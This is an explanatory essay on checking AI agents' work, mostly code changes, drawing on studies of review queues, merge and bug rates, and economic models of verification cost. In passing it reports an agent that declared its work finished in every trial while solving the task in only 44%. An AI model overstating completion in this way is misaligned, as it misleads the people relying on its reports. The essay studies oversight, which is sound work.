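# Checking the work of AI agents with other agents, and why checking becomes the bottleneck

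## What agents deliver and what it means to check it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and looks at the results until it has produced a deliverable, which is a finished piece of work for someone to use, such as a code change, a report, an analysis or a mathematical proof. Somebody has to accept the deliverable before anyone relies on it, and acceptance matters because the receiver then bears the consequences unless a contract assigns them differently. Checking, or verification, is how the receiver finds out whether the work does what the requester asked and is safe to rely on. Agents now produce work faster than people can check it, so organisations have begun to hand part of the checking to other agents, called review agents. The agent that made the work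 is called the producing agent.

AI now writes most new code at Anthropic and Google, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared code) as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), wrote in April that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

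Both companies sell the models in question and report these numbers about themselves. They also count different things. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude, and concedes that the tracing has gaps and that lines measure quantity over quality. Pichai does not define "new code" or say how closely an engineer reads it before approving it. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on an outside study in the journal *Science*, which found that about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub were AI-written. The study covers a far wider population than two AI companies, so it doesn't contradict their figures, but it is a better guide to what an ordinary organisation might have been receiving at the time.

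### From request to acceptance

Most code is submitted as a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before anyone merges it. Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders over £50, but the checkout page still charges for it. A developer reports this as an issue, an entry in the project's list of things to fix. She then assigns the issue to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, from the same menu she would use to assign it to a colleague. She can also add an instruction, such as a request to keep the change short.

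The agent works in its own temporary computing environment. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore and change the code there and run automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspect or untidy code). A session lasts at most 59 minutes. The agent can change only the repository, or project, that the developer chose, and open only one pull request for the task. Its work is visible in a log and in commits (saved, labelled changes).

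Most projects have automated workflows that build the software and run its tests on each change, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, by default, these workflows don't run on an agent's pull request until a person inspects the change and presses a button, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets. If the project's rules require approvals, approval from the developer who gave the agent the job doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the pull request.

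Until recently, the reviewer was normally a person. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic agent review to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. On 1 September, it began letting administrators count a review agent's approval toward the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default and still in public preview, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

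As a final check, the shop can block merges into the main branch, from which it releases its software, until certain conditions hold. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the usual ones: enough approving reviews, a pass on named automated checks, every review comment resolved, and sometimes a successful trial deployment. The shop can also have GitHub cancel an approval if someone edits the change afterward. By default, administrators can bypass all of these rules. Once the conditions hold, someone accepts the work by merging the pull request, and from then on the new code determines what customers pay.

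A report or a financial analysis goes through the same process with fewer formal controls. Someone asks for it, an agent writes it, and a manager opens the attachment and forwards it. Forwarding it counts as accepting it, and often nothing blocks that step or records who read what.

### Four questions about one piece of work

"Is it correct?" bundles together several questions that have separate answers.

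The agent's change has to run, which means the shop's code builds and the checkout page loads. It has to meet the written specification, so that an order of £60 ships free and an order of £40 does not. It also has to do what the requester meant. The issue mentioned "orders over £50" but didn't say whether the shop counts the total before or after a discount code, so the agent has to pick one, and either choice satisfies the issue as written. Finally, the change has to be safe to depend on. It might fix shipping but break gift cards, or write customers' addresses to a public log. It might also work but be so tangled that nobody can alter it next year, which is why Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it.

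The same questions apply to other deliverables. For an analysis, "does it run" becomes whether the spreadsheet opens and its totals recompute. The analysis meets the specification if it covers the countries and years requested, and it does what the requester meant if it helps them make the decision they face. An invented citation makes it unsafe to depend on, even if it does well on the other questions.

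Maintainers, the people who look after a shared project, reject work for several distinct reasons. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-made changes that maintainers of free and open-source projects had marked as junk. The maintainers' reasons included changes that did not build, incorrect fixes, and suspected malicious code. But they closed most of the changes without comment, so the stated reasons come from a minority of cases.

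METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a more controlled comparison. It took agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects with tests attached, and asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 of the solutions. Most had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have refused roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they refuse human work. They refused some because the code was poor, some because the change damaged other parts of the project, and some because it did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion is out of date. Still, passing the tests did not show that a change was good enough to accept.

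### Five ways to check, and what each can answer

An agent's claim that it has finished doesn't show that it has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved the task in 44% of them, according to a test outside its control. There are five kinds of check for whether an agent has solved its task.

| Means | Does it run? | Does it meet the written specification? | Does it do what the requester meant? | Is it safe to depend on? |
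|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests and rules | Yes | For the cases that have a test | No | For known hazards only |
| A review agent's judgement | If it can run the work | Yes, with errors | As far as the written context shows it | In part |
| A person's judgement | Yes, slowly | Yes, with errors | Yes, above all if the person is the requester | In part |
| Formal proof | If the proved statement covers it | Yes, for every case the statement covers | No | For the stated properties only |
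| Waiting to see what happens in use | Yes | If a breach shows | Yes, once users complain | Yes, after the harm |

Fixed tests take few resources to run and give the same result every time, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody wrote a test with a discount code, the shop's tests will pass whichever way the agent read the issue. Jarmak makes the same point about tests that never exercised the behaviour that mattered. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, advises teams to write acceptance criteria before the agent starts, so that reviewers have a firmer basis for judgement than whether the code looks reasonable. OpenAI found that tests that come with a pull request can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. A test that looks for the words "Free shipping" on the page will fail a correct fix that prints "Shipping: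 £0".

A review agent can read the issue, the change and the surrounding code together, so it can detect the discount problem without a test for it. It can't determine which answer the shop wants unless someone wrote that down. GitLab describes an infrastructure company that runs review agents on its changes and acknowledges that they are weak at judging architecture and at catching effects across systems and subtle timing bugs in parallel operations.

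Human reviewers can ask the requester, or be the requester, but their judgement is also noisy. When METR showed its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. They rated most of the rest as nearly acceptable, which suggests differences of taste over the final details. Reviewers seem to sense that passing tests proves little about a change. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without an explanation if it had passed CI. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing if an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. The 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they relied more on their own independent reasoning than on tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve AI-written work.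 Both surveys rely on self-reports, and reviewers may be less careful when busy than they say they are.

Formal proof is the strictest and narrowest way to check work. Someone writes a precise statement, such as that the shipping fee is zero for every order total above 50, and a proof-checking program confirms each logical step from the code to that statement. Unlike a test, which covers one order, the proof covers all of them. But the proof is only as good as the statement, so a person still has to judge whether "order total" in the statement matches what the shop means by it. The machine-checked proofs that now accompany some mathematical papers require the same kind of judgment.

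The last resort is to release the work and watch for problems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents, dated December 2024 to July 2025, after they were merged into public projects. Projects later undid 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. Releasing work exposes problems that nobody thought to test for, but someone has to notice a problem before the change is undone, and by then it has already affected customers.

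### How to describe the performance of a check

Four terms recur from here on, and an invented example illustrates three of them. An agent produces 100 changes, 20 defective and 80 sound. A check flags 15 of the defective changes and 8 of the sound ones.

The catch rate is the share of defective deliverables that the check flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound deliverables that it wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches use. If this is the only check and the shop merges everything it does not flag, 5 defects escape. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken, which in this batch is 8 out of 23, or about 35%. METR's study reports the second kind of figure. Maintainers reviewed patches that automated tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found that the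 tests had rejected valid work for one of them. This 1 in 27 is a share of rejections, so it does not measure how often the tests reject sound work.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and concluded that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them. The sample includes only escaped defects, not bugs that earlier checks had caught, so the result may not hold for defects in general. Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate, and a high catch rate means little without one, because a check that flagged every change would catch every bug.

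Review capacity is the number of deliverables that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. Three reviewers who each spend four hours a day reviewing, at half an hour per change, can check 24 changes a day. If agents send 40, the other 16 either wait in a growing queue or go through without a proper check.

### Why most of the evidence comes from software

Software projects keep records that other trades do not. GitHub stores each change, the accounts that proposed and reviewed it, the test results and the timestamps. Anyone can download these records for public projects, so researchers can compare thousands of agent-written changes with human ones and see which ones someone later undid.

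The records may still not show whether a person or an agent made a decision, because they identify accounts and an agent can work through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. One of roughly typical size changed 922 lines. It passed the required check, and then a script brought it up to date with the main branch. That final version received an approval and passed the check again, and the lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. GitHub recorded each of these steps, but not whether a person or an agent had decided to approve and to merge.

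Authorship has the same problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) sorts pull requests by fixed rules and counts any without the mark of a coding agent or a bot as human. At Bashi AI, that rule would have mislabeled 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests from the lead's account that Manji could compare with saved agent sessions, because agents had opened them. Bashi AI is one small team that relies heavily on agents, so the error is probably smaller elsewhere. Still, the "human" group in such studies is likely to contain some agents' work, which would tend to hide real differences between human and agent work.

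Results from checking code also transfer poorly to other deliverables. A code change usually comes with tests, and its owner can often undo it in minutes. A market analysis has no test suite, and if a board closes a factory because of a wrong figure in it, there will be no recorded revert to mark the error. Catch rates from software therefore probably overstate how well an agent or a person would check a report.

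## Finding out whether checking is the bottleneck

Checking is the bottleneck when an extra hour of it would put more finished work into use than an extra hour spent anywhere else. A long review queue suggests this, but a short one doesn't rule it out, because people who fall behind tend to check less carefully or leave some work unchecked. So a diagnosis has to cover how thorough the checks are and what happens to the work afterward, as well as how long it waits.

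### Why faster production runs into checking

Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight to produce the work and two to check it. If an agent makes production ten times faster, production takes 48 minutes and checking still takes two hours. The job now takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if production took no time, checking would still take two hours, so speeding up production alone can't make the job more than five times faster.

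The overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the total time that production used to take and s is how many times faster production becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in the 1960s.

In the example, checking has gone from 20% of the job to 71%. Doubling the speed of production again would save 24 minutes, while doubling that of checking would save an hour. If the agent's work is harder to check, so that checking takes three hours, the overall speed-up drops from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

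This calculation follows one job at a time. When many producers send work to the same reviewers, the work also has to wait its turn. The mean time from arrival to finished review, in days, is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), where both are daily averages. If a team can complete 10 reviews a day and 8 deliverables arrive each day, the mean time is half a working day. If 9.5 arrive, it is two days, so 19% more work quadruples the mean time. The formula stops applying once arrivals reach capacity. If 12 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 2 a day and reaches 40 deliverables after 20 working days.

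These figures come from the simplest model in queueing theory, which treats the team as a single reviewer who takes deliverables in the order they arrive. It assumes that deliverables arrive randomly and independently of each other, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the average arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to stabilize, and that nobody withdraws a deliverable while it waits. If an agent delivers a batch overnight, the arrivals are not independent, and waits are longer than the formula predicts.

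The weakest assumption is that reviewers check just as carefully however long the queue gets. Few organisations would let a backlog grow without limit. They would sooner skim changes or approve some unchecked, which keeps the queue short but makes the checking less thorough.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, since revised) followed one company as this happened. The unnamed company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. It gave the researchers its records and took no part in the analysis.

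The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could use staggered difference-in-differences. They measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a deadline made everyone open 10% more pull requests in March, the subtraction removes that increase.

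The method isolates the effect of AI only if the adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as those colleagues' output. The adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports this assumption. But developers chose when to start, and if someone began working harder in the same month, the estimated effect of AI would include the results of that extra effort.

Developers opened about 12% more pull requests once they started using AI. The gain grew with use, and by April 2026 they were opening about 1.5 times as many as before. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The raw numbers rose more than any of these estimates, from an average of 21 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

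Reviewers' workload depends on the total number of pull requests, whatever caused the increase. That total rose 3.1 times at the company while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that got a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Unlike the productivity estimates, these figures have no comparison group, because the company has only one review process, so He and colleagues could only describe how it changed.

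The percentages don't show how much work this was, but combining them with the growth in volume gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the goal.

| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without a written comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if each reviewer could properly check only a limited number of changes. Almost all of the extra changes were either approved without a written comment or had no human reviewer.

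A review agent had already commented on most of these changes, so a more benign explanation is that the human reviewers found less to add. But the waiting times show that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers measured the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge. Across all merged pull requests, it rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For those that got a human review with comments, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall time fell because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review.

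Changes that the company labelled as AI-made also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than the same developer's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision than the other changes. This is only a correlation, because the AI-made changes may have been harder in ways that their size doesn't capture.

Some of the decline in human review was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began routing changes through AI review and automatic approval, which can be sensible where the errors a check would prevent don't justify the effort of checking. So the figures show that human review did not keep up with the volume of changes, but not that every skipped review was a mistake.

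### What flat merge and revert rates can miss

He and colleagues did not find the increase in rejected or reversed changes that one might expect if thinner review had let through a lot of bad code. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly.

They also looked at whether developers had to repair their AI-made changes. In the seven days after merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference comes from busy developers opening more changes of every kind.

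These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but little more. The merge rate is the weakest evidence because it measures how often work is accepted, and the company had changed how it decided what to accept. The merge rate would rise if reviewers approved everything without scrutiny.

The revert rate counts a defect only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of writing a fix on top of it. Developers may undo changes less often when an agent can write the fix in minutes. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises, because it is a share of all pull requests. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the rate fell.

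Bug fixes grew faster than the total, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs they never had time for, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Their seven-day check doesn't settle it either, since it misses bugs that surface a month later or that a colleague fixes.

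None of these measures covers outages, security holes or code that has become too tangled to change. He et al. acknowledge this and say they can't rule out that quality suffered. The company was also a favourable place to try AI, with unlimited tools and many new repositories, so another organisation that cut human review by as much might do worse.

### Faros's evidence that quality fell

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) gives a much bleaker account of quality. Faros sells dashboards and metrics to engineering departments, so it benefits when managers worry about what they aren't measuring. The report uses two years of records from about 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest and reported the percentage change.

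Faros's results on review load agree with those of He and colleagues. The median time a change spent in review rose 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review rose 156.6%. Merges with no review at all, by a person or an agent, rose 31.3%. That last figure is a relative increase, not the share of changes merged without review. Faros doesn't publish the starting level, so the increase could be from 5% of changes or from 30%. If the figure is for the number of such merges, part of the increase reflects the 16.2% rise in merged pull requests per developer.

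Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that nobody chose to let code merge unread. He says it began when reviewers couldn't keep pace, and people got used to it. That is plausible, and he gets more pull requests on his own open-source projects than he can read. But Faros's records don't show why code merged unread, and the company that He and colleagues studied did choose some of its shortcuts.

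Faros and He and colleagues part ways on what happened after the merge. Faros reports 54% more bugs per developer, 28.7% more bugs per pull request, 57.9% more incidents a month and 242.7% more incidents per pull request. (An incident is a failure in live software, such as an outage.)

The incident figures are inconsistent. If monthly incidents rose 57.9% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose. Most likely, either the figures come from different teams or teams that started with very few incidents had huge percentage increases. Either way, the tripling is a poor estimate of what a typical team should expect. The bug figures are more consistent, because 28.7% more bugs per pull request and 16.2% more pull requests would give about 50% more bugs per developer.

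Much of the disagreement on quality comes from differences in the available data. Faros had records of bugs and incidents, and He and colleagues did not. A company could have both the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found and the rising bug count that Faros found in the same year, so Faros's outcomes are more relevant to somebody deciding whether to rely on the code.

Its method is weaker, however, because Faros had no comparison group. Its figures therefore also reflect anything else that changed as teams adopted AI, such as better incident reporting or a growing product. Faros also didn't adjust for the size of pull requests. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, more than the number of bugs per pull request did, so the number of bugs per line of code may not have risen.

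The organisations may also have checked their work differently. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, agents were reviewing about 84% of changes at the company, compared with 25% in Faros's data. That could explain part of the gap if agent review catches a useful share of defects, but neither source tested this explanation.

Both sources found that review is under strain, using different methods and studying different companies, so I would give that finding more weight than either source's findings on quality. Given the bug figures, a flat revert rate offers little reassurance about quality, but the incident figures are too weak to base plans on.

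### Whether the trouble starts before review

Faros calls the situation "an authoring problem, not a review problem". In its view, code now arrives before it is ready for review, and senior engineers spend their time bringing it up to standard. Rather than adding reviewers, it recommends giving agents better instructions and requiring their code to pass tests before a person sees it.

Messier code could matter as much as a higher volume of work. For the team that can do 10 reviews a day and receives 8, code that makes each review take 25% longer would cut capacity to 8 a day. The queue, which used to clear in half a day, would no longer settle at a stable length. The team would see the same symptoms as if more work had arrived, but hiring reviewers would be an expensive way to fix them.

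Osmani suggests that reviews are also slow because an agent usually discards its reasoning once it has made a change, so the reviewer has to work out what the change was for. He proposes that agents attach a record of what they tried to do and which options they ruled out. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. Faros infers poor code from longer reviews and more comments, but it concedes that some of those comments come from review agents, which tend to be wordy.

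An organisation can find out why its review queue is growing by measuring how long reviewers spend working on each change. If they handle as many changes a day as before and the queue still grows, the cause is volume. If each review takes longer, the organisation should look at the size and condition of the changes it receives. The total time a change spends in review won't distinguish these cases, because a change can spend three days there either waiting untouched or being worked on.

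### Whether the constraint lies beyond review

Faster review helps only if later stages can use the extra output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. The study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who use AI privately. The study reports effects for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

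The gains shrink as the work gets closer to users. With all kinds of AI tools combined, commits rose 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on rose 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software for people to use) rose 30%. The 30% leaves out the most autonomous agents, which add to the commits but can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose about 140%, still far more than releases.

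The figures for interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, show where the gains disappear.

| What the developer produced | Change after adopting an interactive agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% |
| Files changed | +187% |
| Commits | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +26% |
| Releases | +20% |

Much of the loss comes before anyone opens a pull request, and reviewers can't be holding up work they haven't received. Lines of code exaggerate the loss, because agents write wordier code, but the gain still falls from 109% in commits to 65% in pull requests. Developers have to decide which changes belong together, test them and judge whether they are worth submitting. Some of that work is checking by the author, which a faster review queue wouldn't shorten.

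The further drop from 65% to 20% could come from review or from other steps before a release. Demirer and colleagues count pull requests when developers open them, not when someone merges them, so their data don't separate review from those other steps.

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra code adds little without more people to deal with it. In that case, even if the previous stage produced unlimited output, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1% more from the stage before.

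Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75 from the effects of autocomplete, the earliest kind of tool. Those values put the ceiling at about 1.6, meaning that free and unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by about 60% if people there worked as before. Interactive agents exceed this ceiling, with 187% more files changed, because they also do some of the work at later stages. The constraint can therefore move as the tools improve, so a diagnosis from last year may no longer hold.

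The model can't show whether people need to review AI's work, because it assumes that AI output is worthless until somebody has reviewed it, except in fully automated stages. The company that He and colleagues studied merged nearly a third of its changes without human review, so organisations can relax that constraint in practice, at some risk.

More releases don't always lead to more use either. Across four software marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions also rose sharply, Android apps recovered modestly after years of decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. Yet the new apps as a group got no more use in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months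 rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them, since people's attention doesn't grow with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. App stores are also a poor guide to software a company builds for itself or sells under contract, where a customer may be waiting for the feature. But they show that an organisation could fix its review queue and still gain little if it ships things nobody wants.

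In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September article by Eastwood for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Demirer recommends finding out where people spend too much of their time and moving resources there. He mentions merging, releasing and maintaining software as places to look. In the tenth of Faros's data that covers deployment, teams released new software about 11% less often at high levels of AI use, despite merging more. That sample is small and variable, so the result is only a reason to look at one's own releases.

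### Four signs to measure

Four measurements show whether review is under strain. The change over time matters more than the level, so an organisation should calculate them both for a period before it started using agents and for the present.

| Sign | How to measure it | What suggests a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long unreviewed deliverables have waited, at the median and for the slowest tenth | It keeps rising |
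| Load per reviewer | Deliverables reviewed per active reviewer each week, together with their size | It rises while time for review doesn't |
| Share of silent approvals | Human-approved deliverables without a written human comment, divided by all human-approved deliverables | It rises along with the load |
| Share merged unreviewed | Merges with no human review, and merges with no review of any kind, each divided by all merges | It rises without a decision to allow it |

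Queue age should include work that is still waiting, because figures based only on finished reviews leave out whatever is stuck. The clock should also run until the first human response, even if a review agent replied earlier. One team measured it this way because a bot that answers in seconds would otherwise hide the wait for a person. It also helps to track changes whose reviews included comments separately, since at that team's company the overall time improved while those changes still moved slowly.

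The median reviewer's load is a better measure than the average, which a few very busy people can distort. Counting deliverables also understates the work if each one is getting bigger. At the same company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. To read everything, reviewers would have had to read about three and a half times as many lines.

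The share of silent approvals depends heavily on which pull requests are counted. At that company, it stayed near 50% of all pull requests but rose from about 56% to 69% of those that a person reviewed. A silent approval can still follow a careful reading or a spoken conversation, so a manager who sees the share rise should ask reviewers about a few recent cases before drawing conclusions. Setting a target for comments would increase their number without making reviews more careful.

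The share of changes merged without review needs two versions, one that includes changes only an agent reviewed and one that leaves them out, because those changes carry a different risk from changes that nothing reviewed. Both figures can be too low where agents work through people's accounts, as they do at Bashi AI.

The four signs are more informative together. If queue age and load rise while silent approvals and unreviewed merges hold steady, reviewers are still doing their job but need help, or less to review. If queue age stays flat while silent approvals and unreviewed merges rise, checking has probably already become the bottleneck, and the organisation has been relieving it by checking less. If all four are steady and releases haven't grown with production, the bottleneck is somewhere else.

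A manager can start by recording when each report or analysis arrived, who read it, and when somebody first relied on it.

The most direct test is to move a few experienced people from producing work to reviewing it for a month, without lowering the standard, and count how much finished work reaches the people who use it. If that number rises, checking was the bottleneck. If the reviewers clear the queue and the number doesn't change, the next place to look is what happens after approval.

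## Deciding how much checking is worth paying for

Even where checking is the bottleneck, more of it can cost more than it saves. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports contain a serious error, and each error that gets through costs the firm £2,000. An unchecked report then costs the firm £100 on average. A check that catches three-quarters of the errors saves £75 per report, so it is worth buying if its price plus the cost of false alarms is less than £75 per report. If a contract caps the firm's loss at £400 per error, the same check saves the firm only £15 per report, although the errors do as much harm as before.

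Two economic models from early 2026 build on this kind of calculation. One is about which work people can afford to check at all, and the other about how much checking a worker will choose to do. Neither uses measured costs, so they are more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for setting a budget.

### The cost of a check and the budget for it

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each with a cost to automate and a cost to verify. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.) The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls for every task as chips and data accumulate.

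The cost to verify is the expert's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the expert's experience. The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, which can be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert who has seen many similar cases can often predict the outcome without waiting.

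Suppose an expert earns £100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. If the truth about a piece of work emerges after 40 hours, checking it costs £400. If the truth takes 4,000 hours to emerge, checking costs £40,000, even if she would spend one afternoon reading the work either way. The formula counts the whole delay because Catalini and colleagues treat the checker as answerable throughout it for errors that haven't surfaced yet. This is a crude way to price responsibility, because it leaves out how likely an error is and how much damage it would do, which anyone guaranteeing the work would want to know.

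The damage an error could do affects the verification budget, the most anyone will pay to have the task checked. People can afford to check a task if verifying it costs less than this budget. The task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks. Agents can do 70 of them more cheaply than people can, people can affordably check 60, and 45 meet both conditions. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions, here 45%. The measurability gap is the share that agents can do more cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check, here 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points.

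Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can understate the danger. Tasks that people can check but agents can't yet do cheaply shrink the gap without making anyone safer. A manager should worry about the 25 tasks in this example that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

### Four kinds of task

The two costs sort every task into one of four regimes.

| Regime | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Is a check within budget? | Example |
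|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A few lines of code that work or fail at once |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A five-year corporate strategy |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe in an old house |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Preparing a successor to run a family firm |

A few lines of code are safe to hand over to an agent because the person who asked for them can run them and see whether they work. An agent can write a corporate strategy in minutes, but nobody will know for years whether it was right. In the meantime, the strategy may produce good quarterly figures and persuasive slides, which is why Catalini and colleagues consider such work dangerously easy to fake. The firm has a strong incentive to use the agent even though it has no affordable way to check the work.

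A robot plumber would be expensive, but the resident can see within minutes whether the pipe still leaks. Preparing a successor takes years of personal attention, and the results take even longer to appear.

If automation gets cheaper and nothing else changes, the pipe moves into the safe zone, but the successor's training moves into the risk zone. So the same improvement in AI can help one department and hurt another, depending on how soon each finds out about its mistakes.

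Firms can also move the boundary by changing their budgets. In the model, a firm does best by spending on checks until another pound would save it less than a pound in losses. Its best budget rises with the number of agents it runs and the share of any damage it must pay for, and falls as the agents become more reliable. A firm that pays for none of the damage has no financial reason to check beyond the minimum, as with the capped contract above.

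### Why a faster expert can be a dearer one

Whether checking gets cheaper as experts get better at it depends on how their pay changes. Catalini and colleagues consider an expert wage proportional to experience raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The cost to verify is the wage divided by experience, so it is proportional to experience raised to the power ζ − 1.

If ζ is 1.5, an expert with four times another's experience needs a quarter of the time for a check, but her hourly wage is eight times as high (4^1.5 = 8), so her check costs twice as much. If ζ were 0.5, her wage would only be double and her check would cost half as much. At ζ = 1, the two experts' checks would cost the same. Catalini and colleagues assume that ζ is above 1 in this part of the argument but don't estimate it, so their claim that checks cost more as experience rises depends on that assumption.

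Taken literally, the formula with ζ above 1 also implies that a firm should hire the least experienced checker available, because he would be the cheapest. This is bad advice for difficult work because the model accounts only for whether a check happens, so a novice who misses half the defects counts the same as an expert who finds them. The firm in the opening example would pay for the expert if the extra defects she caught saved it more than her extra fee.

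A shortage of experts is a more ordinary reason for the cost to rise, and it is enough on its own. If a review tool lets an expert work twice as fast, but demand from firms triples her hourly rate, each check costs 50% more than before. The shortage would ease if more people became good at checking, but Catalini and colleagues doubt that they will as AI takes over the junior work that people learn from.

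### What the gap rests on

Catalini and colleagues expect the measurability gap to widen because their model is built on the assumption that computing power can grow without limit but human experience can't. Agents eventually become the cheaper way to do everything, while people can still check only part of it. The widening follows almost directly from that assumption. Catalini and colleagues haven't calibrated the model to data, so it gives no estimate of how large the gap is today or how quickly it is growing.

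They do offer in support the observation that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they could judge the result in seconds. This fits the model, but those were also the things early systems did best, so their popularity doesn't show that ease of checking was the reason.

The limit on human checking may be less fixed than it is in the model. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that better monitoring can shorten the feedback delay. A company that shows a new checkout page to 1% of its customers finds out about a mistake in hours, without anyone becoming more experienced. If tools like this cut the delay as fast as computing power cuts the cost of automation, the gap needn't widen.

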